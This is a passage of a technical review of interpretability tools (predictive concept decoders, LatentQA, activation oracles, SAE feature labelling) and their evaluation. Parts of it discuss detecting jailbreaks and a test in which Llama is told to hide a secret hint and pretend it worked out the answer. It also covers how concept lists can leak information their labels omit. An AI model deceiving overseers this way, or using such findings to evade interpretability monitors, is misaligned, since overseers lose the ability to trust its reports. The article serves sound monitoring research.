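Performance varied widely, but on average the PCD did better than both LatentQA and asking the subject model directly. On Dream, the PCD with k = 16 reached 50%, while all other methods stayed below 30%. On 3 Words, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the PCD's performance. Awareness generally rose with more pretraining, and on 3 Words it appeared only at around 72 million tokens, the largest budget Huang and colleagues tested on this task.

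To test direct questioning, Huang and colleagues asked Llama what it had been thinking about, either within the same conversation or as an outside observer with a transcript. They tried each version with and without the harmful reply. Llama sometimes refused to discuss the reply when it was included, and sometimes carried out the jailbreak instead of answering the question when it was left out. Some of Llama's low score therefore comes from not answering, which doesn't necessarily mean it failed to recognise what had happened.

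The way questions were selected also affects the scores. Because the answers depended heavily on phrasing, Huang and colleagues tried three wordings and kept the one with the highest awareness "for each method and jailbreak". Taking the best of several noisy results inflates a score. The description doesn't make clear whether they chose a wording separately for every prompt or once for each template. If each wording had a true success rate of 20%, choosing separately for every prompt, with five answers per wording, would raise the expected score to 35% by chance alone. Choosing once for each template, with about 250 answers per wording, would add only about two percentage points. All methods had the same advantage, but those whose answers varied more between wordings would have gained more from it.

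Huang and colleagues state in the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper that PCDs "can detect jailbreaks". The experiment measured how often the decoder named the harmful action when an attack had succeeded. To judge a detector, we also need to know how often it raises false alarms, such as on harmless prompts or failed attacks. Failed attacks would be especially informative because they contain the same harmful requests as successful ones. A decoder that merely recovers the request from the activations would name it in both cases.

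### Secret hints

The third task tests whether a decoder can reveal what the subject model has been told to hide. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for the ith prime number, for i from 9,950 to 9,999, and confirmed that it had not memorised the answers. They then repeated the 50 questions, but this time they included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told Llama to hide the hint and pretend to have worked out the answer. With the hint, Llama answered correctly. The decoders received Llama's activations on the user's message and were asked whether the assistant was using any shortcuts. Each decoder gave ten answers per question.

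The PCD without its bottleneck revealed the hint most often, and LatentQA did so almost as often. Llama itself, when asked directly, did much worse and tended to invent a clever trick. With the bottleneck and k = 16, the PCD achieved nontrivial performance only after 72 million tokens of pretraining, and it still did worse than LatentQA. So on this task, requiring a short list of concepts behind each answer makes the answers less accurate.

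Llama's poor result is unsurprising, since its prompt told it to lie. The decoders' success is also less impressive than it looks, because they may have only recovered the prompt's text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem text inversion. The hint is visible in the prompt, and the sample answers closely follow the prompt's wording. One PCD answer mentions a "top-secret shortcut" and the recommendation to pretend, and one LatentQA answer quotes a prime number that it attributes to the question. A decoder could therefore succeed by detecting that the prompt contains a hint, without detecting that the model used it.

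This matters less for measuring how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. Even if both decoders only recover text, the comparison shows that 16 concepts per token preserve less of the relevant text than a raw activation does. But the 50 prompts are nearly identical apart from the numbers, so the 500 answers per method thoroughly test only a single case.

Huang and colleagues report no test of the decoders on the same questions without the hint, so a general tendency to answer "yes" could have raised a score. A tendency to answer "no" can instead hide what a decoder detects. When Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle to detect sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. The oracle usually answered "No", but it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. The k = 16 decoder might likewise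 have detected more hints than it reported.

### Injected concepts

The prompt in the fourth task is only the word "Hi," so the decoder cannot find the answer there. The test comes from Lindsey (2025), who injected concepts into the activations of Claude Opus 4 and found that the model could report them about 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues used the same 58 concepts, including volcanoes, betrayal and bread, with Llama as the subject model.

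For each concept, GPT-5-mini wrote two short passages with similar wording, only one of which hinted at the concept. The difference between their activations gave a vector v, and Huang and colleagues shifted the activations on the greeting towards v with a strength of 3:

ã = a + 3v

They passed ã to each decoder and asked whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. For comparison, they injected the same vectors into Llama while it answered a similar question about itself. Each method gave ten answers per concept, and GPT-5-mini classified each answer as directly relevant, related or unrelated.

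The PCD named directly relevant concepts much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself, although its training included no altered activations. More pretraining improved the k = 16 version until it matched the version without a bottleneck. One sampled answer for "trumpets" listed trumpets, guitars and drums, and one for "dog" described a virtual assistant.

The encoder suits this test because it scores each concept with a dot product, so the injection raises the score of concept i by 3 w_i·v. Concepts whose directions are close to v move up the ranking, and at this strength many should enter the top 16. A belief that the model forms by itself may be much weaker, or may not lie along a single direction. Still, LatentQA received the same altered activations and usually failed to name the concept. Since it had the information, its failure has to do with what its decoder had learned.

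### A training constraint

The results so far give different prices for the bottleneck depending on the task and the baseline.

| Task | PCD with k = 16, compared with LatentQA | Effect of removing the PCD's bottleneck after 72 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| User attributes | Comparable from 36 million tokens | Lower accuracy |
| Jailbreak awareness | 50% on Dream, against less than 30% for LatentQA | More than triple the performance on 3 Words |
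| Secret hints | Behind | Best result of any method |
| Injected concepts | Much better | About the same |

With its bottleneck removed, a PCD did substantially better than LatentQA on jailbreaks and injected concepts, and slightly better on hints. The two then have the same architecture. Both decoders started as copies of Llama, were trained on the same text and questions, and receive the same raw activations. If the bottleneck only discarded information, removing it could at best make the PCD as accurate as LatentQA, and we would expect the PCD to do a little worse because raw activations are new to its decoder. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute a favourable inductive bias to PCD training, meaning that the training favours solutions that work well on new tasks.

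They suggest that the bottleneck forces the decoder to use more specific concepts. A LatentQA decoder can perhaps reduce its training loss using whatever is easiest to read in the activation, such as the general topic. A PCD decoder receives 16 components per token and has to use each of them. If so, the bottleneck is useful during training even if the user later removes it.

It may seem odd that the decoder can read raw activations at all. The encoder's starting values, with W_emb as the transpose of W_enc, offer a likely reason. At first its output is

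a′ = Σ_(i in top 16) (w_i·a) w_i

and its dot product with the original activation is

a·a′ = Σ_(i in top 16) (w_i·a)²

This sum cannot be negative, so a′ never points away from a. Before training, a′ is a rough approximation of a in the same coordinates. Training changes both matrices, but if some of the resemblance survives, a raw activation is like a fuller version of the decoder's usual input.

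The evidence does not show that the benefit comes from concepts in particular. Training on incomplete inputs often makes networks more robust, as with dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training. A LatentQA decoder trained on activations with random directions removed would be a good control. If it did as well as the PCD, the advantage would come from incomplete inputs in general. Huang and colleagues do not report such a control. They also compare one PCD with one LatentQA decoder at the 72-million-token budget, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for part of the difference.

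The LatentQA baseline may also be weaker than necessary. *Activation Oracles* used many kinds of training questions because earlier decoders, including the one for beliefs about users, had trained on a narrow range of tasks. Huang and colleagues' baseline has the same limitation, and so does the PCD. Bauer and colleagues have since raised an activation oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435 on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance. They used better questions, activations from several layers, text written by the subject model, and a stronger injection of the activations into the decoder. The better questions alone raised the score to 0.310. No one has tested whether training with a bottleneck still helps a decoder with these improvements.

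Related designs that keep the bottleneck in place commonly lose some accuracy. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a version of the language model Qwen that must predict its next word through a concept layer. A matched model without the layer was stronger overall. The concept version was better at predicting auxiliary verbs, such as "has" or "will", but clearly worse at predicting verbs with a specific meaning. That weakness resembles the PCD's difficulty with hints, where the decoder has to recover particular details of a message. The comparison is only an analogy, because the Qwen model's concepts were not very sparse and it was predicting its own next word rather than explaining another model.

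### Changing k at test time

Huang and colleagues also tried loosening the bottleneck rather than removing it. They used the same PCD, trained with k = 16, but let through the top 32 or 64 concepts. On jailbreaks, k = 32 increased awareness, which shows that some useful concepts fall just below the usual cut-off. Going to k = 64 sometimes reduced awareness.

Concepts 33 to 64 may still carry useful information despite this reduction. Throughout training, the decoder received only blends of exactly 16 concept embeddings, so a blend of 64 is out of distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. It includes many weakly active concepts that were always left out during training. It can also be longer. If the embeddings have equal length and strength and are all at right angles to one another, 64 of them add up to a vector twice as long as 16 would. The score therefore reflects both the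 information that the extra concepts add and the effect of making the input less familiar to the decoder.

For the same reason, these tests cannot show how much sparsity reduces accuracy. To measure that, researchers would have to train a separate PCD for each value of k and test each one at the value it trained with. Huang and colleagues did train some PCDs with more active concepts, mostly on 18 million tokens, but they reported only how interpretable the concepts were, finding at most slight gains, and not how accurate the answers were at each k. Someone who needs better hint detection therefore cannot tell whether 32 concepts per token would be enough or several hundred would be needed.

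### One model and no replication

All these results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. A larger model has wider activations and probably represents more concepts on each token, so 16 could be too few. A larger decoder might also infer more from the same list.

GPT-5-mini judged all the answers except those to the multiple-choice questions about users, and Huang and colleagues do not report checking its judgements against human ratings. The fairly concrete judging rules help, especially the requirement that an answer name the full harmful action. But Bauer and colleagues warn that language-model judges are noisy on open-ended answers and that several of their own measures changed with the phrasing of the prompt. Such noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on Dream, but it makes small differences hard to interpret, such as the one between LatentQA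 and the unbottlenecked PCD on hints.

No independent group appears to have replicated the PCD results. Bauer and colleagues cite the work as part of the same research programme, but their experiments test activation oracles, which have no bottleneck. In the comments on Jacob Steinhardt's companion post to the PCD paper, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), the team wrote that it was still building a dataset of tasks for evaluating interpretability assistants and was looking for ideas.

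## Do the listed concepts show why the decoder gave its answer?

A PCD gives up some accuracy on some tasks so that people can check its answers. In a post presenting the method, Huang and colleagues write that "any claim traces back to a small set of concepts" that people can inspect. This could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a person can read the concepts, that the decoder's answer depends on them, or that they reflect why the subject model acted as it did.

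Only the claim about dependence follows from the architecture. For a question q and activations a, the probability of an answer y satisfies

p(y | q, a) = p(y | q, E(a))

where E(a) is the list of active concepts and their strengths at each token. If two messages produce identical lists, the decoder must answer in the same way apart from random sampling, however much the activations differ. But the equation covers only the list as a whole. It doesn't single out the concepts that mattered, and it would also hold for a decoder that ignored the list and always gave the same answer. Someone who picks one concept out of 200 entries and says that it produced the answer is going beyond what the design guarantees.

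The subject model's reasons are a further step away. A concept can be present at layer 15 without affecting the output, just as a probe can detect a property that the model never uses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, make a similar separation for SAEs. They replaced a model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and used the result to bound the original model's expected loss:

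R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

Here R(proxy) is the expected loss when the model runs on reconstructions built from a fixed pool of features, and ε is the average change in loss caused by reconstruction. The last term is the range of the loss, Δ, times the probability η that an input needs a feature outside the pool. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the bounds were lower than the loss of a uniform guess. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal claim only faithfulness to the model's predictions, and leave open whether people can understand the features and whether individual features have causal effects. This test can't be applied directly to a PCD, because a PCD doesn't reconstruct the activation.

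### How readable are the concepts?

Huang and colleagues compared the auto-interp scores of PCD concepts and SAE features at several training budgets. The PCD concepts scored higher below 36 million tokens, but their scores later levelled off and standard SAEs with k = 50 overtook them. The SAEs had about three times as many active features per token, so the comparison doesn't control for list length. Allowing more active concepts raised the PCD's scores slightly at most, and Huang and colleagues note that it makes the list harder for people to interpret.

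The plateau matters because the main motivation for training the whole system on prediction was that it should keep improving with more data. It may come from the training signal rather than from the PCD's architecture. Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the subject model's output instead of the activation itself. They inserted each reconstruction back into the subject model and minimised

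KL(p, p′)

where p and p′ are its next-token probabilities with the original and the reconstructed activations. One version compared predictions on the tokens whose activations they had replaced, and another on the tokens that followed. The scores of these SAEs levelled off too. A possible reason is that reconstruction provides 4,096 target numbers for every activation, whereas the PCD's pretraining provides 16 target tokens for 16 activations. Huang and colleagues suggest richer objectives or better architectures as ways past the plateau.

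Huang and colleagues also used the injected-concept experiment to compare the dictionaries without the decoder. For each injected vector v, they took the 16 encoder directions in each dictionary with the largest dot product with v, and GPT-5-mini judged whether their labels were relevant. Both dictionaries reliably had at least one related concept among the 16, but the SAE had more that were directly relevant. They therefore acknowledge that an ordinary SAE may remain the best dictionary for examining what Llama's activations contain.

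The randomly chosen examples show how uneven the PCD's labels are. One concept for "denim" has a label about the words "jeans" and "denim", and one for "xylophones" is about cowbells. One label for "betrayal" describes the words "functionality" or "features" in web forums. One concept for "Fibonacci" concerns a blank token in array-like structures, although a sampled decoder answer correctly named the Fibonacci sequence and mentioned the golden ratio. Other concepts among the 16 may have been clearer. The ranking also used v alone, whereas the decoder received concepts from the greeting with v added, so its list may have been different. Still, a correct answer can come with concepts that would not help anyone check it.

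A clear label can also be puzzling. In a published example from the user-attribute task, the concepts offered for "male" have labels about the names Jeff and Luis. Suppose the decoder answers that the user with brain fog is a man, and the Jeff concept is active although nobody in the conversation is called Jeff. The concept may respond to men in general, and most strongly to the name. Or the decoder may have learned to use it for something the label doesn't describe. Running the encoder on messages from men that contain no names would help distinguish these cases. A high auto-interp score on web passages wouldn't, if most of the concept's strong activity there is on names.

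### Auditing two surprising answers

Huang and colleagues tried using the concept list to audit refusals and arithmetic. Llama refused all 50 harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and typically cited the user's safety. The researchers then asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half the time, the decoder mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label covering "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts", along with circumstances of responsibility and references to future events.

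In the arithmetic case, Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, but date-related concepts were among the most active on over 90% of the questions.

Their case for treating agreement between the label and the answer as corroboration is that the process that wrote the label had no access to the decoder's answer. If the decoder answers "liability" and the concept is labeled "legal", two different processes have produced similar descriptions. This is some evidence that the concept is not an arbitrary signal between encoder and decoder, since the label of such a signal would be unlikely to match the answer. But both descriptions come from the same concept, which the decoder reads and the label describes. Their agreement can support a reading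 of the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept influenced Llama.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), also at Transluce, had traced Llama's decimal errors to neurons related to dates, and suppressing those neurons corrected the errors. The decoder and the concept list both point to this cause, which an intervention had already established. No comparable evidence exists for the refusals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether a model "genuinely" cares about safety or is concerned about legal consequences. They are more cautious in their post on the method than in the paper, suggesting only that liability "may also play a role" and describing the results as preliminary.

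The wording of the questions may have encouraged these answers. A chatbot has no body to protect, so a decoder asked whether the chatbot is concerned about itself could naturally guess legal trouble for its maker from general knowledge. Similarly, 9.11 looks like a date, and the question about decimals excluded numbers as an answer. Asking the same questions with concept lists from unrelated messages would show how often the decoder gives these answers anyway.

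### What can a nearly constant concept explain?

The legal concept was missing from the top of the list in only two of the 50 refusals, while the decoder mentioned liability in about half. Suppose that it gave one answer per prompt and mentioned liability exactly 25 times. The counts most favourable to the concept as an explanation would be these:

| | Decoder mentions liability | Decoder does not |
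|---|---|---|
| Legal concept active | 25 | 23 |
| Legal concept not active | 0 | 2 |

Even then, the decoder would mention liability in 52% of the prompts with the concept, compared with 50% of all prompts. With the least favourable counts, the figure would be 48%. The concept's presence therefore can't explain why the decoder mentioned liability for one prompt and not for another. Differences in the concept's strength, other concepts, or chance in sampling the answer might explain it. The concept could still be necessary for all the liability answers, but showing this would require cases in which it is absent. Similarly, in the decimal results, if each question had one answer, at least 60% of the questions would have had an active date concept and an answer that did not mention dates.

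A nearly constant concept can still be evidence that something is present in all 50 prompts. How much evidence depends on how often it is active elsewhere. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

LR = P(concept active | legal concern) / P(concept active | no legal concern)

Suppose the ratio's numerator is 96%, as in the refusals, and we estimate the denominator from how often the concept is active on ordinary requests that raise no legal issue. If it is active on 90% of them, the ratio is 1.07, and someone who had thought a legal concern 50% likely would now think it 52% likely. If it is active on 10%, the ratio is 9.6 and the probability rises from 50% to 91%.

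Huang and colleagues do not give the rate on ordinary requests. It may be high, because the label mentions full stops first and the bomb request they print ends with one. They could check by running the encoder on a few hundred harmless requests in the same format, such as one for instructions to build a birdhouse. Even if the rate is low, a concept for illegality might be active only because most of the 50 requests involve crimes, with no connection to the reason for refusing. Requests that are dangerous but legal would help to separate these explanations.

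The dates raise a further problem, since any of several date concepts could count as a match. A question of ten tokens gives 160 concept entries. If each one independently had a 2% chance of a label related to dates, the share of questions with at least one match would be

1 − 0.98^160 ≈ 96%

Real lists contain repeats, and Huang and colleagues considered only the most active concepts, so this overstates the chance of a coincidence. But it shows that a figure above 90% means little without the corresponding figure for questions unrelated to dates or decimals.

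### How a concept can carry more than its label

A concept that passes these checks may still give the decoder information that its label doesn't describe. This leakage is a known problem in concept bottleneck models, and it can occur even when the concepts aren't trained for the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to output the probabilities that an image showed a four and that it showed a five, using a dataset with no fours or fives. A second network then used only those two probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were always "no", so predictions based on them would be random guesses with 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

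The two probabilities depended on how far each image lay from the network's learned boundary for the concept. Images of one digit may look slightly more like a four than images of another, and the second network learned to use such differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the effect geometrically. Computing the concepts projects the data onto a smaller space and preserves some of the data's structure. The score of a PCD concept is also a projection, w_i·a plus an offset, so it can reflect anything that changes the activation along w_i.

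Joint training can make the problem worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. A network using the true values of those two reached an AUROC of 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. It had encoded information about the missing concept in the strengths of the other two, and either strength could predict the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75.

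Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. A learned concept may carry more information about the final answer than its true counterpart does, or more information about another concept. With I for mutual information, C_i for the true concept, Ĉ_i for the learned one and Y for the answer, these are

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

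I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

They list incomplete sets of concepts, overly expressive representations and weak supervision of the concepts among the causes of leakage. A PCD's concepts are not trained to match human labels, which corresponds to setting λ, the weight on concept errors, to zero. C_i is therefore whatever concept the feature is later labeled with, and any information the decoder uses beyond that label counts as leakage.

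A private code could use the strengths of concepts or their combinations. For example, the purse concept might be slightly active when a user sounds anxious and strongly active when the text mentions a purse. Or the concepts for Jeff and for cowbells might together mean something that neither label suggests. The frozen encoder can't create a new code for the questions about users, but a PCD's decoder can learn to use any regularities that pretraining has left in the list. Mahinpei and colleagues' network for odd and even digits also learned from a fixed set of concepts and still found the extra information.

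### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate all leakage is a mistake, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete and a classifier limited to them may be too inaccurate to use. On a bird identification task with only 22 named concepts, a model with no leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model that also used 500 unlabelled numbers was 73.3% accurate, and it predicted the named concepts almost as well.

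He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the named concepts lack, and it must sit in a separate component, so that changing a concept's value leaves the rest intact. He compares the second condition to the goal of SAE research that each feature should respond to a single concept. To achieve benign leakage, he adds a penalty to training:

L_int = average loss on the final answer after setting every concept to its true value

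With this penalty, the model with 500 extra numbers gave better answers when a person corrected its concepts. Without it, large models of this kind hardly responded to corrections. The penalty also made the model use its concepts more like the model without leakage did. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most influential inputs matched that model's, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

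This is a good argument for classifiers, where the main goal is an accurate answer and a partial explanation is better than none. A PCD's list, however, is meant to help people check the answer. If half of the reason for an answer comes from information that the labels don't mention, someone checking the labels may approve the answer for the wrong reason. PCD training also contains nothing like L_int, which would be difficult to add because nobody knows the true values of 32,768 unlabelled concepts.

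Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with Parisini and colleagues about leakage, but both rely on interventions to check whether a model uses its concepts properly. Parisini and colleagues call behaviour under intervention the only robust indicator of interpretability in a concept bottleneck model. An audit of a PCD could apply the same standard.

### Tests that would detect a private code

The most direct test is to delete a concept from the list and ask the question again. The effect of concept i on an answer y is

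Δ_i = log p_D(y | q, E(a)) − log p_D(y | q, E(a) without i)

In the refusal case, a researcher could delete the legal concept at every token and check whether the decoder becomes less likely to give an answer about liability. As a control, they could delete an unrelated concept of similar strength. If deleting the legal concept has no more effect than the control, that concept doesn't explain the answer by itself, although another legal concept may have taken its place. The researcher could also swap the legal concept into the list for a harmless request, which should make the decoder more likely to mention the law. Deleting one concept leaves 15 entries per token at the affected positions, which departs much less from the training data than the 64 entries that Huang and colleagues tried.

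Another test removes the information in the strengths. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that graded concepts ĉ add to their on-or-off versions c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. For a PCD, one could set each active concept to its average strength and keep the inactive ones at zero. A large drop in accuracy would show that the decoder needs the strengths. Some of that need may be legitimate, since a message can be more or less about the law. An unchanged accuracy would not rule out a code based on combinations, either. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained on-or-off concepts as free of leakage by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless ones captured a surprising amount about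 their images. A PCD has thousands of concepts that never had to match a human definition, so the warning from Mahinpei and colleagues is more relevant to it.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage can go unnoticed because it doesn't directly reduce a model's performance. In one of its examples, the concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to predict "male". The paper's proposed test keeps only the concepts least related to the answer and compares how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict it. If the learned concepts predict it better, they are leaking. For the user with brain fog, this would mean removing every concept whose label has any connection with gender, including the names, and asking about gender again. If the decoder still answered correctly, it would be using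 information that the labels don't convey.

The result of replacing the decoder is harder to interpret. A new decoder trained on the same frozen concepts might do just as well, which would show that the original decoder isn't the only one that can use the information. But the new decoder could learn the same hidden associations from its training data, while a reader that knew only the concepts' labels could not.

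| Test | What it could reveal | Reported for a PCD? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or swap one concept and ask again | Whether the answer depends on the concept that seems to explain it | No |
| Round strengths to on or off | Whether the decoder relies on exact strengths | No |
| Keep only concepts unrelated to the question | Whether irrelevant labels hide relevant information | No |
| Replace the decoder and keep the concepts | Whether the concepts work for another reader | No; Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder instead |
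| Change k or remove the bottleneck | Whether more information improves the answers | Yes |

Deletion would require the least compute of the missing tests, because it needs no further training and the subject model doesn't have to run again. But researchers would have to intervene on Llama to find out whether the legal concept affects its refusals. They could remove the direction w_i from Llama's activations at layer 15, as in amnesic probing, and see whether it still refuses and still gives the same reason.

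## How does a language model name dictionary features, and how good are the names?

A dictionary feature starts out as a numbered direction, so anyone who reads a list of active features depends on their labels, as in the audits of Llama's refusals and arithmetic. Labelling hundreds of thousands of features by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models, which work either from passages on which a feature is active or from the feature direction itself.

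### Labels from examples

In the usual method, a language model called the explainer receives the passages on which a feature is most active, with the most active words marked, and describes what the passages have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this method to millions of features across several models and types of dictionary. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, offers labels of this kind.

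The quality of a feature's name depends on the examples used to write it. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested this for image features with a detection test, the yes-or-no version of the auto-interp test, on which guessing scores about 50%. On synthetic faces, the score rose from 48.2% with one example to 60.9% with 24. For real images, the examples that activated a feature most strongly were often a poor choice. One feature for weakly stained tissue was most active on empty microscope slides. On satellite images, the most strongly activating examples gave a score of 65.0%, compared with 71.2% for examples drawn at random from the more active half. Text pipelines that use only the top passages may have the same problem.

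### Faults in example-based labels

Many published labels fail a manual check. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Among the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label.

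Some labels are poor because of the feature rather than the explainer, since no short label is correct for a feature that lacks a single pattern. *SAGE* (2025) points out that many SAE features respond to several distinct patterns, and proposes an automated process that considers several explanations while it investigates a feature.

Even when a feature's activations follow a clear pattern, its label may be too broad. One Gemma feature was consistently most active on the word "sometimes" but was labelled "introduces contingencies". A reader of that label would also expect it to be active on "if" and "unless". Another was consistently most active on "nasty" but was labelled "describing bad or unpleasant things". Feldhus and Kopf trace this complaint to the first work on automatic labelling, which found that language models often write overly generic summaries. They add that a label's wording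 depends heavily on the prompt and on which model writes it.

Broad labels also make it hard to tell similar features apart. If five features share the label "recent events", a reader who knows only the label has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. McCann (2026), whom Meng and colleagues cite, calls this descriptive collision.

The explainer can also label a feature with something that merely appears alongside what it responds to. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with photographs. One feature responded to branches, but the images that activated it most also contained birds, and the explainer wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." The same could happen with text. Suppose a feature tracks the assumption that a user is a woman and is most active in conversations about menopause. An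 explainer reading those conversations could easily label it "menopause symptoms", and someone searching the labels for assumptions about gender would miss it.

Even a perfect description of the examples that activate a feature may leave out the feature's effect on the model's output. For example, a feature might be active on the names of countries and make the model more likely to name their capitals, but its label would still be "country names". Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that labels based on examples can miss such effects.

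### The cost of labelling every dictionary

Each new dictionary has its own features, so researchers have to repeat the whole process, even for a second dictionary trained on the same layer of the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them. At that rate, about nine cents per feature, a dictionary of 262,144 features would cost about $24,000, and the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, would cost about $3.1 million. Skipping the scoring would cut the cost by 90%, but researchers would not know which labels to trust.

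In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call detailed explanations prohibitively expensive. They cut the cost by 55% by running the simulation on segments of text, and developed a measure for choosing a promising dictionary before explaining its features. They labelled 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror, a small number compared with a whole dictionary.

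### Labels from the feature direction

Meng and colleagues trained language models to name a feature without any example passages. They call such a model a verbalizer. It receives a fixed prompt that asks it to complete the sentence "The target concept is:". While the model processes the prompt, the researchers add the feature direction v to the activations on its last four tokens, at the layer where the dictionary was trained:

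h′ = h + α n̄ v̂, where v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Here h is the original activation on one of these tokens, and n̄ is the average length of the four activations. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by n̄ gives every feature an addition of the same relative size. With α = 0.2, the addition is a fifth as long as the average activation. This norm matching removes the need to search for a suitable strength for each feature. Changing α between 0.1 and 1 made little difference, but the labels were much worse at 0.01.

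Training adjusts only the final normalisation, the output layer and the layers above the injection. The layers below stay frozen because the feature directions were defined in the space of activations those layers produce, and changing them could change what a direction means. The verbalizer learns to write a feature's known label from its direction by minimising the same loss as a LatentQA decoder.

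The known labels come from Neuronpedia, and a language-model judge first filters them because so many are unreliable. The judge keeps a feature only if its top passages share a consistent pattern and its label is specific and fits at least 87.5% of them. Training sets ranged from 12,000 to 48,000 feature-label pairs, depending on how many passed. The largest verbalizer took about two hours to train on four A100 GPUs. Once trained, a verbalizer needs only a short prompt to label a new feature, and its answer is at most 15 tokens long.

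### How often do the labels agree?

The main measure is how often a language-model judge rates the verbalizer's label as agreeing with the Neuronpedia label. Meng and colleagues used three test sets, all made up of features that were not used in training. The train-standard set has 1,000 features from across the dictionary that passed the same filter as the training data. The gold set has 1,000 features that passed a stricter filter, and the low-index set has 200 from the start of the dictionary that passed that stricter filter too. The dictionaries come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection, and their training prioritizes low-index features when reconstructing activations.

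| Model and layer | Training pairs | Train-standard | Low-index | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 12,000 | 19.6% | 33.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 48,000 | 5.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 12,000 | 32.9% | 51.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 49.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 24,000 | 26.7% | 51.5% | 24.5% |

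The difference between 52.3% and 5.5% reflects both model size and layer. About a quarter of the way up the layers, with 12,000 pairs per model, agreement rises from 19.6% for the smallest model to 48.1% for the largest. Within each model, agreement tends to fall at later layers, where fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words. The 1B model has three layers above layer 22, while the 27B model has 45 above layer 16. Each layer also has its own dictionary, so some of the difference may come from the features themselves.

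Most of the ability to name features appears after little training. Before training, the 27B model agreed with the reference on 1.6% of the train-standard features. After training on 1,500 pairs, it agreed on 36.4% of them, and on 74.0% of low-index features.

These percentages describe only features that passed the filter. Layer 31 of the 27B model had enough pairs for a training set of 12,000 but apparently not for one of 24,000. Counting the test sets, fewer than about 10% of that dictionary's 262,144 features can have passed. At layer 16, the calculated share is at least 19%. For the rest of the dictionary, agreement with the reference would mean little. The verbalizer produces a fluent label for any direction it receives, even when a feature's passages have no common pattern, and it was not trained to decline to answer.

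When labels disagree, the verbalizer's label isn't always the wrong one, and labels can also match too easily. The judge accepts two labels if one is a subset of the other or if they are strongly associated, so "sometimes" and "introduces contingencies" could count as a match. The measure is meant to show that the new labels are good, but it barely penalises them for being too broad and doesn't test whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

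### Other dictionaries and other models

If a trained verbalizer worked on new dictionaries, it could remove much of the repeated work of naming features. Meng and colleagues tried the layer-16 verbalizer, with no further training, on a dictionary of about 65,000 features from the same layer. It agreed with the reference on 64.4% of the train-standard set, more than on its own dictionary. But on low-index features, agreement fell from 80.5% on its own dictionary to 56.5% on the new one, and Meng and colleagues don't explain why.

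For a different subject model, the feature directions lie in a different space and may have a different length. The solution is a linear adapter,

A(x) = Wx + b

which learns to turn the smaller model's activations on ordinary text into the 27B model's activations on the same tokens. It needs no feature labels. Since a feature direction is a change to an activation, the adapter maps it to the corresponding change:

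A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv

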